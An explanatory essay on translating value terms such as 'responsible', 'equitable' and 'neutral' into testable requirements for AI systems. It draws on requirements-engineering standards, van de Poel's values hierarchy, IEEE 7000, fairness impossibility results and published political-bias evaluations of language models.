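# Turning words like "ethical" and "responsible" into testable requirements for AI systems

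## What makes a requirement testable

Legislators, armed forces and standards bodies ask that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be ethical, responsible, trustworthy, fair or careful. People use these value terms both to describe a thing and to express approval of it. Engineers build AI systems from requirements, and buyers and authorities use requirements to decide whether to accept them. A requirement is a statement of what a system, or the people making it, must do or be. Turning a value term into a requirement takes some systems engineering and law, and a fair amount of moral philosophy.

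A contract requirement such as "The system shall be responsible" can't be tested because it doesn't specify what behaviour to test, what to measure, what score is good enough, or under what conditions to test. Two testers could run the same trials on the same system and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need along with its constraints and conditions. The summary sheet *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), distinguishes a need, which is an expectation, from a requirement, which is an obligation the parties have agreed to.

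Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements ("Did we build it right?", in INCOSE's shorthand). Validation checks whether those requirements capture what people needed ("Are we building the right thing?"). A hiring tool could pass verification by meeting every number in its specification, but its requirements would fail validation if those numbers didn't measure the unfairness that worried the people who commissioned it.

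A buyer or authority uses an acceptance test to decide whether to accept a system. The test's acceptance criterion consists of a measure (the quantity or observation the tester records), a threshold, and the conditions under which the tester records the measure.

### Wording that a tester can use

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 defines the qualities of a well-formed requirement, and the INCOSE guide translates them into rules that a reviewer can check (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*). Four of these qualities matter most for value terms.

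- **Unambiguous:** every intended reader takes the sentence the same way. INCOSE's example of failure is the customer who tells a barber "I want it over my ears" and could mean hair that covers the ears or hair that stops above them.
- **Singular:** the sentence states one capability or characteristic. If a system passes half of a double requirement, nobody can say whether it passed.
- **Feasible:** some solution exists within the limits of cost, time, law, ethics and safety. A demand for 100% reliability fails here.
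- **Verifiable:** the wording allows evidence to satisfy the approving authority. Somebody therefore has to hold that authority, and it helps a great deal if they settle what evidence they want before the tests begin.

One of the 42 rules in the full *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) warns against vague adjectives such as "adequate", "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sufficient". NASA's checklist *How to Write a Good Requirement* adds "safe" and "robust" to the list of unverifiable terms. Neither list includes "responsible" or "ethical", so a reviewer or a word-scanning program that relied on these lists could miss both.

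Another rule is to avoid escape clauses such as "where possible", "as appropriate" and "to the extent practical". INCOSE objects that they give the developer an excuse, and that a supplier could read the whole duty as optional even though the sentence says "shall". The phrase "be able to" has a similar defect, because a system that succeeds once in 100 attempts is, strictly, able to do the task. This matters for AI systems because their outputs often vary from one run to the next.

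INCOSE also gives examples of how to repair vague requirements. "The system shall usually be online" becomes a requirement for availability above a stated percentage over a stated number of hours. A flight information system that must track "relevant aircraft" becomes one that must track each aircraft within 20 kilometres of the airfield. INCOSE comments that the word "relevant" leaves the developer to decide which aircraft matter, when that decision belongs to the customer. "Responsible" creates the same problem on a larger scale, because a developer who receives the word will pick a meaning and build to it, quite possibly in good faith.

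INCOSE accepts a word like "safe" in a requirement at the level of business management if it is unambiguous there and engineers break it down into verifiable requirements at lower levels. Lawmakers sometimes choose a vague word on purpose. Problems arise when testers are given the same word without that breakdown. At their level, a complete requirement states what the system does, how well, and under what conditions.

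INCOSE recognises four standard methods of verification, and Arief and colleagues add a fifth.

| Method | What people do |
|---|---|
| Test | Run the system under controlled conditions and measure the result |
| Demonstration | Operate the system and watch whether a function works |
| Analysis | Calculate, model or simulate |
| Inspection | Examine the item itself or its documents |
| Formal proof | Show mathematically that a property holds for every input in a range |

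The wording of a requirement largely determines how to verify it. If a requirement says that an aircraft shall include flight-performance instruments, an inspector can confirm by looking that they are there, though they may not record the parameters anybody needs. If it says that the aircraft shall measure certain named parameters, somebody has to run a test, which costs more than an inspection but gives the buyer much more information.

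### Why value terms resist

Philosophers would say that most value terms express thick concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) roughly defines a thick concept as a specific evaluative concept that is also substantially descriptive. "Courageous" and "generous" express thick concepts, while "good" and "wrong" express thin ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish". To call an act selfish is to call it bad in some way, but a bad act is selfish only if the agent gave herself a certain priority over others. Bernard Williams, who coined the term, held that such concepts are "guided by the world", because the facts bear on whether they apply, and "action-guiding", because somebody often has a reason to act when they do. *Making Intelligence* (2022) extends the idea to AI benchmarks, treating "intelligence"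 as a term of praise that also purports to describe facts about ability.

An acceptance criterion is meant to keep a word's description and leave out the approval it expresses. The philosopher John McDowell argued that this can't be done in general for thick concepts. If "responsible" did split into a neutral description, covering exactly the right cases, and an attitude of approval, then an outsider who knew only the description could sort new cases as competent speakers do, without understanding why anyone approves. McDowell thought that no outsider could do this. If he was right, no such description exists. A test script is an extreme case of such an outsider, because it has only the description to work from.

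Philippa Foot held that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. The first description looks free of evaluation, so her example suggests that a factual description can sometimes settle whether an evaluative word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common reply, based on the word "lewd", that people can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still decline to condemn it.

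For acceptance testing, a buyer and a supplier need only a description of "responsible" that both accept for one system in stated conditions. It does not have to match the word in every case a speaker might imagine, which is the point in dispute. If McDowell's argument is sound, they can conclude from a pass that the system met the criterion, but they need a further judgement to conclude that it is responsible.

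People also disagree about what the words mean. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to argue that "fair" and "neutral", like "game", have no single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Political neutrality in a language model could mean refusing a question, avoiding it or answering it in a reflectively neutral way, and a metric for any one of these captures only part of the concept. The paper recommends keeping several metrics even when they are inconsistent. This preserves more of the concept, but acceptance testers then need a rule for what happens when a system passes on one metric and fails on another.

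A literature review, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that writers often use "responsible AI" interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI", yet the four sets of terms it compared overlapped by only 24%. Writers also disagree about how the concepts relate. According to *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023), some make responsibility a component of trustworthiness, some make trustworthiness a prerequisite for responsibility, and others treat both as principles of ethical AI. A contract that asks for a "responsible and trustworthy" system might therefore contain one requirement, two separate requirements, or one requirement that includes the other.

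A value term doesn't set a threshold, even when people agree on its meaning. Systems can be more or less fair or careful, and how much is enough depends on the job. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) argues that different AI systems, even within the same social system, do not all need the same degree of accuracy or fairness. It proposes a "trustworthiness profile" for each system, a collection of capabilities that designers specify in writing and evaluate.

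The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, as quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". This definition is sensible, but a tester can't use it until somebody lists the stakeholders and their expectations.

### What the requirement is about

An outcome requirement governs how the system behaves or performs, such as the share of pedestrians it must detect at night. A process requirement governs what the developer or operator does, such as carrying out a fairness review before each release and keeping a record of it. Both are legitimate, and ISO/IEC/IEEE define a constraint to include limits on the development process as well as on the product. NASA wants the two kept separate, with "the product shall" statements in the product requirements and people's tasks in the statement of work.

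Much of the guidance that institutions publish on responsible AI can be turned into process requirements fairly easily. *AI and Ethics* (2021) sets out Australia's ethics principles, which include contestability (people significantly affected by a system should have a timely process for challenging it) and accountability (those responsible for each phase of the system's life should be identifiable). An inspector can check whether a complaints procedure exists, how many days it takes and who is named as responsible for each phase.

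The weakness, as in the aircraft example, is that inspection confirms only that the instruments are there or that the review took place. A careless fairness review and a thorough one can leave much the same record, and either could precede the release of an unfair system. Outcome requirements also have gaps. A harm that occurs once in ten million uses will probably not appear in a test of practical length, and testing cannot establish who will be held responsible when it does occur. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) drew on 205 academic items and 69 from governments and companies, and sorted the practices into governance, process and product. They recommend building ethical principles into the product and checking them there, with process and governance practices as a complement. Without such practices, they write, published principles leave practitioners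 "with nothing much beyond truisms".

Testability also depends on what a value term describes. "Reliable" describes a system. *Update Opacity* follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in defining reliability as continued correct operation under expected conditions over time, which an engineer can start working on immediately. "Responsible" mostly describes people and organisations. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that responsibility requires institutional arrangements for deciding who answers for harm, as well as certain behaviour, and that responsibility for a system's flaws belongs to those who design, deploy and operate it. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum's account, which *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) summarises, also centres on developers and organisations taking responsibility for their systems.

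"Trustworthy" covers both reliability, which belongs to the system, and accountability, which mostly belongs to the organisation. Michael Winikoff's prerequisites for trusting an autonomous system, also in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, are similarly mixed. Institutions should provide a social framework for recourse, the system should be able to explain decisions that harm the user, and the people checking the system should carry out verification and validation.

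"The system shall be responsible" is vague, but its more basic fault is probably that it has the wrong subject. INCOSE's rules require a subject and verb that suit the entity the requirement applies to. A drafter can change the subject ("The supplier shall name the person who decides whether to withdraw the system after a serious incident") and get a process requirement that can be checked by inspection. Or the drafter can keep the system as the subject and choose a verb for something it does.

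### One requirement rewritten

A medical-image diagnosis service, an example that Arief and colleagues work through, can illustrate the second route. The buyer's first draft might read, "The service shall, where possible, handle poor-quality images responsibly."

"Where possible" can be deleted immediately. The buyer has to decide what "responsibly" means. In the example, the user requirement defines it as giving no diagnosis when image quality falls outside the service's operating conditions, the situations in which it is meant to work. This describes a behaviour but gives no measure of "quality", so the team narrows it to blur. A neural network assigns each image a blur score, and an input gate withholds the diagnosis when the score exceeds 0.35. The requirement can now read, "When an input image is blurred, the service shall withhold its diagnosis", with "blurred" defined in the project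 glossary.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Property | The service withholds its diagnosis from blurred images |
| Measure | Share of blurred test images that receive no diagnosis |
| Threshold | 100% |
| Conditions | Images from an agreed blurred test set, submitted through the normal input gate |
| Verification method | Test |

INCOSE advises against absolutes, but the 100% requirement is feasible here because it applies to a finite set of images that both parties can examine. To address images outside the set, Arief and colleagues also require formal proof. For each image in a blurred certification set, changing any of the pixel values by up to 8/255 must not lower the blur score to the threshold. They record a fail only if an actual image breaks this rule. If the proof software cannot certify an image, they record the result as inconclusive, because the software's bounds are sound but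 sometimes loose.

The rewritten requirement is testable but much narrower than the draft. A service that refused every image would pass, so the buyer also needs a requirement for sharp images. The buyer probably needs another for telling the clinician what has happened, such as the example's requirement that the interface display the abstention. Blur is only one kind of poor image quality, so in Arief and colleagues' software, a pass on blur does not count as a pass on the broader user requirement about image quality. That requirement stays inconclusive until it has its own test.

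## Breaking a value down into requirements

The buyer of the image-diagnosis service made several choices in turning "responsibly" into a blur score, and could have made each one differently. In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed laying out such choices in a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm here is a statement of what designers should aim for or avoid in a particular setting.

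One of van de Poel's examples is housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and the norms include enough living space for each hen and laying nests. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of a lecture he gave, lists two requirements that follow from the living space norm and that an inspector can check with a tape measure: at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

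Van de Poel calls the downward steps specification because each one adds content that suits the context. To go up, a reader asks of each item, "For the sake of what?" Van de Poel's slides, also titled *Design for values*, apply this question to biofuel. The fuel should come from a non-edible crop to avoid raising food prices. Avoiding higher prices serves justice among people alive today, which is part of sustainability. Going up can also expose gaps. A non-edible crop could still raise food prices by pushing food crops off farmland, so the slides list a separate requirement that the crop not compete for agricultural land.

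None of the steps from a value down to a requirement follows by logic alone. Getting from "enough living space" to 450 square centimetres takes further premises about which of a hen's behaviours matter and how much more an egg may cost. People who start from the same value reach different numbers. The RSPCA, a British animal-welfare charity, lists the UK legal minimum for caged hens as 750 square centimetres of cage per hen, of which 600 must be usable. Its own indoor scheme works out at 1,111 usable square centimetres. A cage with 700 square centimetres per hen would satisfy the figure in van de Poel's example and fail the other two. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) make the same point about AI when they break the value of avoiding harm down into technical requirements and add that no route is exclusive or exhaustive.

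Before anyone specifies a value, somebody has to decide what it means. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, calls this conceptualisation and illustrates it with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. A third conception, contextual integrity, holds that data should flow only where the norms of the setting allow, for example to a doctor but not to an employer, so designers must establish those norms and build them in. Van de Poel objects that the three-level diagram has no place for this step and proposes a fourth level. The objection seems right for acceptance testing, because a supplier could build for secrecy, pass every secrecy test, and deliver an app that is useless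 to a buyer who wanted control.

An audience member at the lecture asked whether someone who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel acknowledged that the question matters morally and that his method does not cover it. The hierarchy yields requirements for a system that someone has already decided to build.

### IEEE 7000, stage by stage

The hierarchy does not specify who should fill it in, or in what order. IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a process for filling it in. The international standards bodies adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. It has four main stages, and a fifth process governs what the organisation records and discloses.

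In the first stage, the team describes how and where the system will operate and whom it will affect, including people who never use it. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) shows why the setting matters. Students in Vienna analysed a location-tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. A group that had first read a list of ethical principles named privacy as the main issue. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and were willing to share their location in return.

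The second stage elicits values and ranks them. Stakeholders answer three questions, each from a different moral theory:

- What values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the project team's own principles does it affect that they think society should preserve? (duty ethics)

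A team can add a fourth question from the local culture's tradition. The choice of questions influences the answers. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found that different moral theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology. Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the values and check the ranking against the law and international guidelines. In the shop example, this check could lead them to rank privacy above helpfulness again.

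Ranking values doesn't determine how much of a lower-ranked value the project may give up. Van de Poel's slides compare three designs that score differently on privacy and explainability. Design A scores 5 and 1, B scores 3 and 3, and C scores 2 and 5. If privacy has a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2, A wins with 17 points and B comes last with 15. But if the buyer requires at least 3 on each value, only B qualifies. Acceptance criteria usually set minimums like this, so a supplier who optimised the weighted total could have its design rejected.

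In the third stage, the team writes ethical value requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler's example goes from privacy to informed consent, and then to a requirement that users can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and "comprehensible for laypeople". They add that a team can set measurable thresholds at this point. It should, because "easily" and "comprehensible" would fail the INCOSE rules. For example, the team could require that 90% of a panel of lay users correctly answer five questions about what will happen to their data.

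In the fourth stage, the team turns these into system requirements by identifying what could stop each one from being met. For consent, a threat might be an update that sends data to a new recipient. The matching control might require the app to block the transfer until the user agrees again, which a tester can check directly. Other controls are the organisation's responsibility, such as hiring enough staff to respond when customers use the shop's help button. For high-risk systems, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and documents the risk that remains.

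Throughout, the team keeps a Value Register, a numbered record that links each value to its requirements, and those requirements to the threats and controls. An auditor can use it to see why the team made or rejected a choice.

An organisation conforms to IEEE 7000 by carrying out its mandatory steps, so a certificate of conformity would show that it followed the process. The standard states that using it cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who use it. It also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. It works best when a system's context is known, and less well for something like a generic camera system. By the same reasoning, it should suit a chatbot for medical advice better than a general-purpose language model.

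The published case studies mostly concern the early stages. In *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*, Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar (2019) worked with a start-up that was planning a telemedicine service in Austria. Innovation management students found 54 distinct ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. Managers were reluctant to change course once they had fixed the business purpose. In a second case, the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform estimated that Value-based Engineering would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development.

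Both belonged to the working group that wrote the standard, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair. More importantly, these findings are counts of the concerns people raised. They are decent evidence that the method leads a team to consider more concerns, but they don't show that the finished systems treated anyone better.

### Grades and software qualities

A German scheme goes further towards measurement. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a foundation, published it in a report that worked through transparency, justice and accountability. The engineering association VDE then made it the basis of a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, under the title *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022). Each value has criteria, each criterion has indicators in the form of questions, and the observables are the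 facts that answer them. The 2020 report proposed grades from A to G for each value, with A the best. A simplified chain for transparency could look like this:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | The developer discloses where the training data came from |
| Indicator | Do records show the origin of the data? |
| Observables and grades | Complete log of all data sets: A. Log held only by the data supplier: D. No log: G |

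In practice, a value has many indicators, so the rating also needs a rule for combining the answers into one letter grade. The observable in this chain is a record, so a developer could earn an A by keeping perfect records of badly skewed data.

VDE (2022) took the energy label on household appliances as its model. Unlike a refrigerator's grade, which is based on measured electricity use, a transparency grade depends on which facts the drafters decided to look for. The Bertelsmann Stiftung intended graded ratings instead of a yes/no seal, and a joint specification that IEEE helped launch in 2024 keeps that approach, according to Casadomo (2024). The specification grades six principles but drops accountability, which was one of the six values in the 2020 report.

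Buyers can still use grades to accept or reject a system by setting minimum grades. Hallensleben (2023), who led VDE's project, shows a sample rating of A for privacy, D for transparency and B for fairness. A buyer who required at least a B on every value would reject that system, while one who cared only about privacy would accept it.

The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) extends an existing model of software quality to AI systems. It places robustness under reliability, and transparency and user controllability under usability. It also includes the mitigation of societal and ethical risks under freedom from risk, in the part of the model that covers the effects of use. The standard gives engineers a shared list of properties to specify, but the project still has to choose the thresholds.

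*AI and Ethics* classifies these values differently. It groups fairness, privacy and reliability with software qualities, but treats transparency as a governance issue, along with contestability and accountability. The classification affects testing. A tester who treats transparency as a product quality might check whether users understand the system's explanations, while an inspector who treats it as a governance issue might check what the company has disclosed.

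### An equitable triage tool

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads each emergency patient's intake record and assigns an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5. The draft contract includes the clause "The triage tool shall be equitable." Two drafting teams could work down the hierarchy from this clause as follows, with numbers invented for the example.

| Level | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
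| Conception of equity | Patients with the same clinical need get the same treatment | Every group of patients gets the same protection from dangerous mistakes |
| Norm | The tool should ignore characteristics with no clinical bearing | The tool should recognise urgent cases reliably in every group |
| Requirement | When two records differ only in the patient's preferred language, the tool shall assign both the same level | Among patients whom a clinical panel places at level 1 or 2, the tool shall assign a less urgent level than the panel's to at most 5% in each language group |
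| Test | 2,000 matched pairs of records, all of which must agree | 1,000 past urgent cases from each language group |

Both requirements are testable, and a reasonable person could defend either, but they can conflict. For example, patients who speak little of the hospital's main language might describe their symptoms more briefly. A tool that ignores language would pass the first test, but it would have less information about these patients, so it might underrate 9% of their urgent cases and fail the second. The supplier could respond by raising the urgency by one level whenever a patient needs an interpreter. If that cut the error rate to 4%, the tool would pass the second test but fail the first, because matched records would no longer get the same level.

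Van de Poel describes two ways to resolve such conflicts without weighing one value against another. Respecification means looking for another adequate reading of the values that doesn't produce the conflict. Innovation means finding a new design that avoids it. Here the hospital might give every patient a structured questionnaire in their own language. The records would then be equally informative, and the tool could ignore language and still catch the urgent cases. This would take staff time, and the supplier couldn't do it alone.

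Both teams also made choices that the table does not show. They picked language over, say, disability or income, and they trusted a clinical panel to define urgency. Neither requirement covers patients who never reach the hospital. *Responsible nudging for social good* derives requirements for a digital health assistant from fairness by way of two norms, and likewise presents its result as one of many possible translations.

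### If principles don't decide

The triage example supports an objection the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt raised in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that AI principles postpone the hard part of ethics, which is turning values into good practice. Medicine also relies on broad principles, but doctors share the aim of serving the patient and have long-standing professional norms, proven methods for applying the principles, and legal accountability when they fail. AI developers had little of this. Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on principles can hide deep political disagreement. Hospital managers and a patients' group could both sign a contract that says "equitable" and discover that they wanted different things only when somebody drafts the test.

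*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) likewise called the consensus on AI principles "fragile" because the lists use different terms and may not mean the same thing. It cites a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources for dealing with ethical questions.

More methods exist now, though they tend to stop just short of setting a measurable threshold. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, propose combining a catalogue of concerns about machine learning with a set of templates for requirements documents. Their example is a hiring platform. One sample requirement is that the system must comply with the EU AI Act, which leaves lawyers to work out what compliance involves. Another is that a plain-language explanation must accompany each decision, but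 it includes no measure of plainness. In this short vision paper, they call for case studies to test the idea.

In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a certification scheme that is much more detailed. They drew on 38 documents and broke reliability alone into 36 objectives with 105 means of compliance. But one of those means is for the applicant to define the expected performance, so two applicants could satisfy it with very different standards. The scheme did not yet cover fairness or data privacy.

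*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) extracted 43 ethical requirements from guidelines, documentation frameworks and model cards, the documents that developers publish with an AI model. All ten of the cards it examined covered training or evaluation data and results, but developers tended to overlook fairness, explainability and user autonomy. Most of the 43 requirements begin with "explain", as in explaining the measures that protect privacy, so a developer can satisfy such a requirement by clearly describing weak measures.

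Arief and colleagues (2026) arrived at a threshold in their work on blurred images, but a person still had to decide that blur was what mattered.

None of this refutes Mittelstadt, and van de Poel would agree that values don't determine requirements. The best reply is that people can at least contest a choice that has been recorded. Van de Poel suggested using the hierarchy to map stakeholders' views and find the level at which they start to disagree. The managers and the patients' group might learn that they agree about the danger of missed cases and disagree only about the 5%. People with different conceptions of equity may also accept the same requirements, perhaps both of the ones in the table, and the hospital can then run its acceptance test without deciding which conception is right.

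A record can be misused, though. People can build a hierarchy from the bottom up, so a supplier could run the matched-pairs test on a finished tool, see that it passes, and then write down a conception of equity that fits. Morley and colleagues use the term "ethics shopping" for picking principles to justify what one already does. Dating the entries and including the rejected alternatives would make this harder. Van de Poel also notes that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful stakeholders. A patients' group can contest the 5% only if the hospital shows them the figure and somebody has the authority to change it.

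## Choosing a measure and what it leaves out

The 5% limit in the triage example comes at the end of a chain. The hospital starts with a concept (equity), chooses a definition (equal protection from dangerous mistakes), picks a measure (the share of each language group's urgent cases that the tool rates lower than the clinical panel did), and gets a number from test records, such as 4%. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take this chain from the social sciences and argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair software come from a mismatch between a concept and its measure.

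Every step involves assumptions, even for something as simple as height. Somebody has to decide whether shoes count, and for a wheelchair user, sitting height may matter more than standing height. The last step can go wrong even when the definition is sound, as it did with monthly income in the UK's Universal Credit system. The system added up the wages a claimant was paid in a one-month period. If an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, the system could wrongly record a monthly income of £2,000 and cut their benefit.

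### Testing the measure itself

A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree when the thing being measured hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A formula that used students' test results scored his effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can't plausibly have changed that much.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to stand for. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts, which the hospital could apply to its triage measure like this:

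| Type of validity | What to check | The triage measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | Yes. Underrating an urgent case is plainly a dangerous mistake |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Only partly. It ignores care after triage, and rating a level 1 patient as level 2 counts the same as rating them level 5 |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | Compare it with nurses' reviews of dangerous delays in each group |
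| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | It may partly reflect how fully staff recorded each patient's symptoms |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Groups with higher rates should have more patients who deteriorate while waiting |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people have good reason to believe? | Rates should fall when patients have an interpreter |
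| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A supplier could pass by rating every patient level 1, which would make triage useless |

The panel is probably the weakest point. If it works from the same brief records as the tool, both may underrate the same patients, and the measure will count their shared mistake as agreement. Comparing the tool with another wouldn't reveal the mistake if both relied on the same records. COMPAS, which US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, has a similar problem. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, its scores would probably agree with those of other arrest-based tools, which would give false reassurance.

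They treat validity as a matter of degree, so the hospital has to judge whether the measure is good enough for the decision, rather than run these checks as another pass/fail test. It should preferably do this before the 5% goes into a contract. Other researchers have applied the framework to *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a measure of bias in search rankings, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. But *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation.

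### Fairness measures that conflict

The triage measure counts only missed cases. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several broader ways to compare groups. For a tool that flags people as ill, three of them are:

- **Equal selection rates:** the tool flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** the tool wrongly flags the same share of healthy people in each group, and misses the same share of ill people.
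- **Equal predictive value:** among the people the tool flags, the same share in each group are ill.

Each sounds like a reasonable reading of "fair", and a buyer might want all three. Suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 ill people in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, it finds 80% of the ill people, and 80% of the people it flags are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
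|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 200 |
| Healthy people | 500 | 800 |
| Ill people flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Healthy people flagged (false alarms) | 100 | 40 |
| False alarms as a share of healthy people | 20% | 5% |

Predictive value and the share of ill people missed are equal across the two groups, but a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm. Adjusting the tool to equalize one measure makes another unequal. If it flagged 20% of healthy people in group B, as it does in group A, it would produce 160 false alarms alongside 160 correct flags, and predictive value in group B would drop to 50%. If it flagged half of each group, at least 300 of the 500 people flagged in group B would be healthy, because the group has only 200 ill people.

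The general formula takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, M the share of ill people the tool misses, and V its predictive value. In a group of N people, the tool finds N × p × (1 − M) ill people. They make up a share V of everyone it flags, so there are (1 − V)/V false alarms for each of them. Dividing the total number of false alarms by the N × (1 − p) healthy people gives the false alarm rate, F:

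F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

In the example, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 in both groups. The first factor is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the product is 20% for group A and 5% for group B.

Chouldechova's impossibility result follows from this formula. If two groups have different shares of ill people and a tool has the same predictive value for both, it can't also have the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate for both. The exceptions are a tool that raises no false alarms and a useless one that never finds an ill person.

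This explains the dispute about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS rated Black defendants who didn't reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who didn't. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its predictive value was equal for both groups, and both claims were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, as measured by arrests. With equal predictive value and equal miss rates, the formula would put the false alarm rate for Black defendants at about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, and that the choice between values was hidden in the mathematics, where the people it affected couldn't see it.

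Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for tools that give each person a probability, such as the probability of being ill. In each group, 30% of the people who get a score of 30% should turn out to be ill, and likewise for every other score. The average score of ill people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of healthy people. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of ill people. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two cases is close to true. The result holds however the scores are produced, including by a human expert.

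A contract that demands equal error rates and equal predictive value will therefore usually fail INCOSE's test of feasibility, but limits are easier to meet than equalities. The screening tool would meet a requirement for at most 25% false alarms, at most 25% misses and at least 75% predictive value in every group. The buyer should know before signing that this requirement would still allow false alarm rates of 20% in one group and 5% in another.

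### Measuring "neutral"

A model's answers can't be checked for political neutrality the way medical answers can be checked against a diagnosis. Buyers still want neutrality, and a US executive order calls for AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". OpenAI and Anthropic published tests in late 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) respectively.

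| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500: five questions on each of 100 topics, from charged liberal to charged conservative | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with each pair making requests from opposing sides |
| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusal | Giving one side a less helpful, detailed or well-supported answer, with separate measures for opposing views and refusals |
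| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Scale | 0 to 1, lower is better | 0 to 100%, higher is better |
| Results | Worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, with GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

These measure different things. A model that enthusiastically agreed with an angry liberal and then with an angry conservative could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it helped both equally. OpenAI's grader would penalise both answers for amplifying the user's slant. But OpenAI's grader scores each response separately, so it could miss that one of two acceptable answers is noticeably more persuasive than the other.

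OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's figure would mean bias in fewer than 1 in 500 political responses, which is still low but much less striking.

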